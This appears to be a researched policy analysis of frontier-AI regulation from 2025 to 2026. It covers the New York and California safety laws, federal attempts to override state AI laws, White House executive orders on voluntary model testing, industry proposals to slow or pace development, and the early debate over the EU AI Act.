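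The bill New York's legislature passed was still tougher than California's SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including events that increased the risk of serious harm but had not yet hurt anyone. That would include a theft of model weights, which SB 53 as signed requires companies to report only if someone is injured. State officials could read the parts of a safety protocol that a company withheld from the public, except for material protected by federal law. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, roughly what SB 1047 would have imposed for a model that cost $100 million to train.

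Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language based on California's law. The agreement removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

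The super PAC Leading the Future had said the act would help China. Hochul publicly justified the amended act on the grounds of consistency between states, saying it built on California's framework and created a common standard while the federal government lagged behind. OpenAI had also argued that companies should not have to follow conflicting state laws, which was the part of its case that did not depend on China. New York could also have achieved consistency by keeping its stricter rules and waiting for California to adopt them, but Newsom had already signed SB 53.

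### What compliance has cost

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Eleven months later, no developer appears to have published what it spends on compliance. The official estimates are of the state's own costs. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight more staff and about $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, although legislators later gave some of that work to another office. The state's first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027.

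The law's text sets no waiting period. A developer can release a model without permission and publish the required report the same day. The leading companies already publish a longer document with their models, often called a system card, and can include the report in it. For them the law adds some work, including a summary for the state every three months. A company might still postpone a release to finish a test that its own safety plan requires. It could avoid that by promising fewer tests, though critics would probably notice.

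OpenAI endorsed the similar Illinois bill after four months under SB 53, which also suggests that the burden is light. OpenAI may have wanted matching state laws mainly to prevent stricter ones, but that would still mean it found these acceptable.

Estimates of the American lead differ by months, so they can't show whether state safety laws shorten it by a few days.

The warning that SB 1047 would let China take the lead remains untested because the bill never became law. SB 53's first year provides little evidence about it, since Wiener had to drop the duties most likely to cause delay before Newsom would sign. The amended RAISE Act takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to report a serious incident within three days of discovering it, whereas California allows 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger.

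## The campaign to override state AI laws

Opponents of state AI laws have made a national issue of differences like the one between New York's three-day deadline and California's fifteen-day one. In their version of the race argument, American companies must obey many differing state laws while Chinese companies have one national policy, so Congress should override the states. On November 18, 2025, President Trump used his social network, Truth Social, to ask for one federal standard in place of fifty state regimes. He wrote, "If we don't, then China will easily catch us in the AI race."

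### What follows from differing laws

Following several laws takes more work than following one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends 1,000 hours writing the safety report that one state requires, and that two more states with similar laws each add 50 hours for their own forms and deadlines. Replacing the state laws with a federal law that imposes the same duties would save 100 of the 1,100 hours. Forbidding the states to regulate, with no federal law, would save all 1,100. But the developer would spend 1,000 of those hours under any single law with these duties, so the differences between states justify saving only the other 100. A federal law would remove those differences whether it was strict or lenient.

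Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI risk, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models have substantially identical transparency provisions. A developer can usually comply with all three laws by meeting the shortest deadline and the longest list of duties. That would stop working if one state required what another prohibited, or if each state had to approve a model before release.

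When Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said that companies could not get fifty approvals from fifty states, and that Chinese companies had a single place to go. But the three states' frontier laws require reports, and in Illinois also audits, rather than licenses. A single regulator can also be slow, as Baidu's six-month wait showed. And China's rules aren't entirely uniform, since Shenzhen and Shanghai passed their own AI regulations in 2022.

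Supporters of preemption have a better case against state laws on the use of AI. States have been scrutinizing how employers use AI and how chatbots treat children, as Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. A startup that sells hiring software in thirty states may face thirty different sets of duties, and it can't afford a lawyer for each. Those differences matter if the contest with China is about which country puts AI to work fastest, but they have much less effect on which country trains the best model.

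### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

The first attempt to override state AI laws included no federal standard to replace them. On May 22, 2025, the House passed H.R. 1, Trump's tax and spending bill, by 215 votes to 214. One section would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters of this moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China.

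The House vote is poor evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium, because they were voting on the whole bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

Senate Republicans had to change the form of the moratorium on state AI laws because they were using a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding. Under his version, a state that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also endangered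 the states' shares of a $42 billion broadband program.

At the end of June, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected to the moratorium. The moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not burden AI too heavily. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment before dawn on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

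The count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz was one of the 99. Once his compromise had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it. They may have been only a few votes short. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the provision, only four Republicans had to join them for it to be removed. Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri had already come out against it.

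### Why invoking China wasn't enough

In a statement explaining her change of mind, Blackburn said the provision could let Big Tech go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's safety and privacy. She didn't dispute that China was a threat. Tennessee had a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and there was no federal law to replace it.

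Forty state attorneys general from both parties had made much the same complaint in a letter to Congress that May. They pointed out that the House bill proposed nothing to replace the laws it would suspend. Seventeen Republican governors also objected, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. They praised the rest of the bill but said that Congress should not take away the states' power to protect their own citizens. A Republican senator could dismiss California's governor as a pro-regulation Democrat more easily than he could dismiss a letter from his own state's Republican governor.

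The race argument also fit the moratorium poorly. Most of the laws the moratorium covered did not affect the speed of frontier development. A ban on copying a singer's voice, for example, does not delay the training of a new model, so removing it does not help the US compete with China. The moratorium's length was also odd. ChatGPT was two and a half years old at the time, and the American lead was less than a year. Someone who thought the next few years would decide the race could have asked for a moratorium of two or three years.

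Cruz invoked China to the end, listing it on the Senate floor with Governor Newsom among those who hated the moratorium. By then, he needed to persuade Republicans who already shared his view of China but were worried about something else.

Public opinion made it easy for senators to vote no. In an April 2025 poll by Eichen and colleagues, 58% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. Party had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for age, ideology and other characteristics. They did not claim that the polls had influenced the senators' votes, and few voters were likely to have been following a provision that even some House members had missed.

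### Murphy's reply

Most opponents of the moratorium talked about children or states' rights and did not address the argument that regulation would make the United States lose the AI race to China. But in an essay that Axios summarized, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called that argument a "fraud" by companies that wanted to make a profit.

Murphy accepted much of the premise. He wrote that America should want the jobs and political power that would come from dominating the AI market, and should want its standards to prevail over China's. But he argued that neither would happen if the industry got its way, and that the United States needed regulation to beat China. He had visited Silicon Valley that March to meet AI companies, investors, whistleblowers and academics. An aide told Axios that the companies and investors all said everything was worth it to win against China. Murphy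 concluded that the companies were really racing one another to market, and pointed to executives such as Sam Altman who had turned against regulation after Trump returned to office.

This is good evidence about the companies' motives, but "fraud" is too strong a word, because a company can be racing its American competitors and still be right that a rule would help Chinese ones.

Murphy's claim that regulation helps a country win needs an explanation of how it does so. One possible explanation is Abiri's view that good rules can speed companies up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri's paper, says that environmental standards did not kill the car industry but created Tesla and BYD. Both companies did benefit from such standards, but BYD is Chinese and also had generous subsidies, so the example doesn't show that rules alone would have been enough. Murphy's argument about American standards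 is stronger, because if Congress adopts none, American companies have no national standard to export.

### From the defense bill to an executive order

In the autumn of 2025, Republican leaders in Congress looked for another bill to attach preemption to. They considered the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and where a provision about China would fit in. In his November post, Trump urged them to add preemption to the defense bill or pass it as a separate bill. But the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans couldn't pass it without Democrats. On December 2, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said it was not the best place for the provision, and the final bill didn't include it.

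Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Its first section describes a race with adversaries for supremacy and says state laws create a patchwork of fifty regimes. Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. The Senate had rejected a similar condition five months earlier.

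Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, correctly replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The president can use an executive order to direct federal lawyers to ask a court to strike down a state law, but the court needs a legal reason, such as a conflict with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress had not passed an AI statute that the state laws could conflict with.

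The administration's main target was Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In the order, Trump complained that the act's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. This objection does not depend on competition with China. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department intervened on the company's side, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Colorado replaced the 2024 act before any court in those suits ruled on its validity. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which mostly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were probably not its only cause. Polis had signed the original law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it, and they had already postponed it once.

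On July 1, seven weeks after Polis signed the replacement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement about laws like Colorado's original one. The commission suggested that federal law implicitly preempts such laws where they conflict with it. EPIC answered that the FTC lacks the authority to preempt state law. As of late November, the statement was still a proposal.

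Despite Trump's threats, other states were passing more AI laws by June 2026, Levy found, though their legislators had moved from broad bills to narrower ones. Governors had vetoed or derailed several of the broad bills as too hard on the industry. By then Illinois had also passed its law on frontier models. A state that expected to lose broadband money might have held back, but legislators could see that the federal government would first have to defend the cut in court.

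### Something to put in its place

The lack of a federal law had helped defeat the moratorium, and in 2026 several supporters of preemption tried to write one. Blackburn released a draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on March 18. It would replace a patchwork of state laws but also protect minors and give people rights over digital replicas of themselves, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. This is consistent with her objection in 2025 to preemption without federal protections. But in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, the law firm Manatt judged the draft unlikely to advance in that form.

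Two days after Blackburn, the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The complaint that state laws differ is a reason for a national standard, but not for a minimally burdensome one.

The most serious attempt to override state AI laws came on June 4, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back a bill, so a danger from an American model influenced her more than the race with China. In July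 they introduced the parts on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws specific to AI, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day |
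| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, which vary with the size of the developer |

Obernolte still appealed to international competition, but by then he was using it to support a federal safety law. He said the June draft would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and he said much the same of the FRONTIER Act in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The June draft was in some ways stricter than the state laws it would have replaced, so anyone who opposed those laws because safety duties slow American companies down should have liked the draft even less. It called for audits twice a year, according to Tech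 Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), while California's legislators had dropped audits from SB 53. Its maximum penalty for a single day was as large as California's maximum for a violation.

The draft also did little about the differences between state laws that cost companies most. It exempted laws on the use and deployment of AI, which vary a good deal, and would have overridden laws on its development, the main ones of which were already similar. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal rules. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks.

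The best case for a federal law rests on the federal government's ability to regulate AI, and has little to do with differing state laws or with China. Bullock argues that AI may require serious regulation within a few years, that only the federal government has the staff and the constitutional role to handle national security, and that it can't build expertise in a few months. He thinks states are badly placed to run a technical audit program. In Illinois, for example, developers will choose and pay their own auditors under vague standards, so auditors may compete by being lenient. Under the draft, a federal agency would license auditors and write conflict-of-interest rules. It could also set a minimum quality for safety documents. At present, Bullock writes, xAI satisfies California's law with a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms.

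None of this requires Congress to override the states, since federal auditors could do their work while California's law stayed in force. Preemption was mainly a concession to win Republican support. Supporters can also argue on democratic grounds that a legislature elected only by Californians should not set rules for a product the whole country uses. That view is reasonable, but it would apply equally to state laws on car emissions, where Congress has long let California set stricter standards.

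Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state laws.

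Bullock called the draft the best federal proposal so far but thought it would do more harm than good as written. No existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure which state laws a court would strike down. He suggested one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would override state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only where it replaced them with strong federal rules on the same subjects. He expected most of the AI safety community to support or at least tolerate that approach. The FRONTIER Act came closer to one-to-one preemption by limiting preemption to those three subjects and explicitly sparing laws on minors, users and state purchasing.

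### Where preemption stood in early December 2026

No federal law had overridden the states' AI laws. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After Democrats won both chambers in November, Rijo concluded that Republicans would be unable to pass preemption for at least two years and that state laws would probably multiply.

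The Democrats can't impose their own version, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute saw the veto as a chance for light-touch legislation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). Hashim instead expected a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, and thought Trump might sign it because AI companies were softening their opposition and the dangers were becoming more obvious.

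On November 19, Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. The federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. It answers Carson's objection, but the argument against differing state laws doesn't support this approach, because every state could still add its own requirements.

It would also give courts a difficult job. Suppose the federal law requires two audits a year and a report within fifteen days of a serious incident, while New York requires no audits but requires the report within three days. If a judge compares the laws as a whole, New York's is probably weaker and is overridden, but if the judge compares them clause by clause, New York keeps its three-day deadline.

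## White House decisions on testing frontier models in 2026

Congress had passed no law on testing frontier models, so in the spring of 2026 the White House tried to set up a testing process by executive order. Officials were reacting to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic kept it from the public but shared it with a small group of companies so they could repair their systems. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to discuss the model, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

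President Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do next. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for new medicines. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March, told Fox Business that Chinese models and others would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), Sacks concluded that the government should harden American systems rather than constrain American companies.

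Most of the draft order did what Sacks recommended. It directed agencies to strengthen their networks, hire more security staff and share information about software flaws. The dispute was about one section, which set up a voluntary review of new models.

### A signing called off

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

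Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether a model it was developing counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using a classified test of hacking ability. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 90 days. The developer and the government would also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early. A company that did not take part would have faced no penalty.

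Trump told reporters the same day that he had postponed the order because he didn't like certain aspects of it and didn't want to get in the way of the American lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Governor Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047 without mentioning China, but Trump gave the race with China as his public reason for stopping even voluntary pre-release testing.

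OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most to lose from a delay, did not share his objection. Kahn reports that both had indicated they favored the voluntary system. Chris Lehane of OpenAI had told reporters the week before that his company believed in working with the government on safety. Their support doesn't prove that the review would have been harmless, since Anthropic was already holding Mythos back and a company on good terms with the government may win contracts. But an investor and the president were citing China against a measure that two leading American developers were willing to accept.

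### The calls to the president

*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened. White House officials had briefed Sacks on the order that week and believed he would support it. On Wednesday night, he began to worry that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory. On Thursday morning, he called Trump without telling the White House staff or his own. He argued that companies were already cooperating, and that federal reviews before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China.

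This account comes from unnamed sources, mainly a senior White House official, and Sacks did not respond to a request for comment. Officials who had been caught by surprise had some reason to blame him. Still, several outlets reported the call, and the arguments match those Sacks makes in public.

The evidence about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is weaker. The Washington Post reported that they too had called Trump and helped persuade him not to sign. Musk replied that this was false, that he still didn't know what was in the order, and that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign". *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Meta also said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump also made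 his decision on Thursday morning, so this doesn't establish whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him before or after it.

Trump may not have needed persuading when Sacks called, because he had already warned in November 2025 that China would catch up if Congress did not override state AI laws. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), citing Politico, describes three camps in the West Wing, one of which wanted light rules so that American companies could compete with China.

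The reports also give explanations that have nothing to do with China.

| Reported cause | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| The order might get in the way of the American lead | Trump, on the record |
| Sacks called Trump and argued against the order | A senior White House official and others, unnamed |
| Musk and Zuckerberg also called and argued against it | Unnamed sources; Musk and Meta deny any call before the decision |
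| Trump "just hates regulation" | One unnamed source |
| Several chief executives could not attend on such short notice | Four unnamed people |

Disputes between agencies may also have played a part. The Commerce Department wanted to keep control of model testing through CAISI, its testing center, while the intelligence agencies were competing for the job. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury would lead the search for software flaws when other agencies had more expertise. Industry officials also objected to the 90 days, and three people told Cai and colleagues that they had pushed for 14.

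### The May draft and the June order

Trump signed an order with the same title twelve days later, on June 2. The Federal Register published the official text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft, so readers can compare the two without relying on unnamed sources. In the table, CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

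| Provision | Draft, May | Signed order, June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Keep the American lead by refusing "overly burdensome regulation", while dealing with new security risks | Same |
| Government networks | Agencies act within 30 days to strengthen them | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | The Treasury sets it up, consulting the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | Same |
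| Which models count as covered | The NSA director decides after consulting other officials | Same |
| Who designs the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting others, including the director of NIST | Same, except that they consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST |
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
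| Licensing | No authority for a compulsory license, preclearance or permit | Same, word for word |
| Hacking with AI | The attorney general gives priority to prosecuting it | Same |

Apart from small wording changes, the only differences are the length of the review and the commerce secretary's place in the chain of command.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Sacks secured the shorter 30-day period, kept the framework voluntary, and pushed with another official for the ban on licensing. The 30-day period was new in June, but the other two provisions were already in the draft that Trump had refused to sign, so Sacks must have won them earlier, if he won them at all. He may also have had to defend them, since some officials reportedly wanted a compulsory system.

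The comparison also makes some explanations for the postponement less likely. If the dispute over agencies had been the main cause, Trump would probably have changed who was in charge, but the NSA and the Treasury kept their roles. A general dislike of regulation is also a less likely explanation, because he signed nearly the same text. The only thing he changed substantially was the 90-day review period, so its length probably mattered to him or to the people he listened to.

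According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it couldn't put off a decision forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. After a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, Trump approved the new version on the night of June 1 because he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, according again to unnamed sources. Anthropic publicly welcomed the order the next day.

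### What the sixty days were worth

Sacks called the change from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because AI labs could now take part "without delaying new model releases", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). He also wrote that the people involved had agreed to apply the order only to models with a large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not to minor updates. The order does not include that limit and leaves the threshold to the NSA director.

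The order doesn't guarantee timely releases, either. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, points out that the 30 days come before a model goes to other trusted partners, not before it goes to the public. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may then have the model to themselves, so a developer that goes through the whole process could keep the public waiting for more than a month.

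Even the original 90-day wait would have done little to reduce the lead over China, because neither version of the order restricted training or internal use of a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was worthwhile overall but still consider a 90-day wait a real drawback, because a lab that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. But the lab that gains most directly from that delay may be another American company that skips the review.

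A shorter review makes a backlog less likely. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each had gone through a 90-day review, officials could have been reviewing all six at once, and the backlog might have slowed even a voluntary process.

In May, Sacks also said on his podcast that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. This weakens his warning about delay, because if companies were already holding models back, the government could have examined them during that time with almost no added delay.

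His best argument was that a voluntary review could become compulsory. Levi and colleagues also thought the framework could lead to more substantial federal oversight, and warned that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts. The ban on licensing only partly answers this concern, because a later president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's. But a president who wanted compulsory reviews would need legal authority for them whether or not a voluntary program existed. A warning about China that depends on what a future president might do is a reason to oppose that future rule more than the present one.

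Dropping the order would also have had drawbacks for American companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that the government would still get access to new models, but through private channels and on terms it set case by case. They expected the government to overreach in an emergency. Other objections to the order applied with or without a foreign rival. For example, officials who help choose the trusted partners can favor some companies over others, and outsiders can't check a classified test.

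The argument for protecting the lead also hindered diplomacy. A person familiar with the matter told WIRED that Bessent could now begin exploring talks with China about a similar framework for both countries. Those talks had been on hold until the administration settled its own policy. The postponement lasted only twelve days, but a country that refuses to test its own models would find it hard to ask another country to test its own.

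### From export controls to self-regulation

The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary process. Before then, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department applied export controls and forced the company to disable it, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

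The administration had postponed a voluntary review to protect the American lead, but a few weeks later it took a new American model off the market. This was worse for the company than a review with a fixed end date, because the company could not plan for it. Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about improvised rules had quickly come true. Sacks could also claim some support for his view, since officials who were supposed to run a voluntary system had used compulsion as soon as a model worried them. But they did so through export controls, a power they already had without the June order.

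In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more regular process in which an industry-funded body would test frontier models under federal supervision. The body would have a board of independent technical experts and would work with government laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hassabis compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the plan, according to Claims Journal (2026).

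Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, in which the new body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as FINRA does. An industry that pays its own regulator may get lenient treatment, and government supervision is meant to reduce this risk of regulatory capture. The plan would not necessarily be slower or faster than a government review.

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who said they had seen a draft order for a new AI regulator, which officials had circulated. By late August, progress had reportedly stopped. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that the administration was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, over the objections of Nvidia and other technology companies. Such a ban could protect American developers from cheap competition at home, but it would not give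 the government a way to find out whether an American model was safe.

### The September call and the accord

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and the leaders of three competing developers, Altman, Hassabis and Musk, backed him. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI and Google had cited international competition when they asked the White House to override state rules. A slowdown could suit companies that are already ahead, because it would save them money and might protect their position. But it would be odd for them to ask for one if they believed it would give China the lead.

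Trump, who was about to receive Xi Jinping in Washington, said he did not want to slow down. On September 29, he met more than a dozen AI and technology executives at the White House and offered them a voluntary accord instead. He told a reporter that "there should be tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, promised internal and external reviews and spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House released the accord that day with an executive order on "super intelligence", and that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

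A voluntary accord falls well short of what the executives had asked for. Companies that want to slow down together need some assurance that the others will too. A law could provide that assurance about American companies, but not about Chinese ones. An accord might provide some of it if outside reviewers can catch a company that breaks its promises and the "consequences" are serious.

### Amodei's plan for pacing development

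Amodei made a more detailed proposal in November, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier labs, put evaluators inside them, and give the government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he did not want a general pause.

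Amodei's wait matters more for competition with China than anything in the May draft. That draft would have let companies use a new model for their own research during the review. Amodei's wait would apply to that use, so it could delay the next model. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length, three 90-day waits would use up an eight-month lead.

That is the worst case. Engineers would still have their older models and could prepare data, run experiments and build data centers during the wait. The wait would also apply only when a model was much stronger than the last. But the time lost would still be more than the few days one can fairly attribute to California's SB 53.

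Amodei proposes to address this problem by lengthening the lead, through the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation that he requested in September, and then using part of it for safety. A country with a 12-month lead, the shortest that Anthropic proposed in May, could wait 90 days three times and still be three months ahead.

The plan is coherent, but it depends on the chip controls working. The plan also makes an agreement with China harder to reach, because the Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold the country back. If the controls failed, the United States would have to choose between dropping the waits and risking its lead. Chinese developers would have more reason to hurry if the controls worked. A lawmaker could reasonably support the testing and the evaluators, which need not delay the next model much, but make the waits depend on the size of the US lead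 or on what China agreed to do.

Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge has some merit, since compulsory testing would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a company that had to start from nothing. Sacks had made a related complaint in May, saying that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to build a permanent new bureaucracy in Washington.

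The charge of regulatory capture fits the waiting period less well. Only a company that has built a much stronger model has to wait, so the rule first burdens the leading companies, which in late 2026 included Anthropic. A competitor with a weaker model could keep working and catch up during those 60 to 90 days. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for rules with high fixed costs that only rich firms could pay, and no restrictions on its own best models.

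Unlike the warning Sacks reportedly gave Trump in May, the charge of regulatory capture does not depend on China. It also does not settle whether the United States would lose its lead because of the wait.

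## Competitiveness and the European Union's AI Act

The best AI models are American, and their closest competitors are Chinese. Opponents of the European Union's AI Act, a broad law that entered into force in August 2024, therefore warn that strict rules will stop Europe from catching up. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, said that "the EU risks falling further behind other locations like the US and China". SOMO, a Dutch group critical of large corporations, quotes this statement in *Innovation or irrelevance*, its study of technology lobbying.

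A country that leads in AI can judge a safety rule by how many months of that lead it would lose. For a country that is behind, the more important question is whether the rule slows its own companies more than foreign ones. The AI Act applies to anyone who offers an AI system in the EU, so OpenAI has to meet the same requirements there as Mistral, a French developer. The requirements may still hurt Mistral more, because it is smaller and depends more on European customers. European businesses that use AI have a stronger complaint, because a German bank, for example, may have to wait for a credit-scoring system that complies with the act, while its competitors in New York do not.

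American companies that were already ahead in AI helped spread the warning that Europe would lose the AI race. SOMO reports that most of the groups giving this warning received money from Big Tech. The warning could still be right, because European businesses buy American models and lose out if those models arrive late.

### General-purpose models in 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the act in April 2021. The proposal reserved the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas such as hiring and law enforcement, and did not cover general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add binding duties for the developers of such models, including checks for risks to fundamental rights.

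That month, executives from about 150 European companies objected to Parliament's version of the law in *Open Letter EU AI Act*. They wrote that it would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and that Europe's future depended on joining the "technological avant-garde". They asked instead for a "proportionate, forward looking" law.

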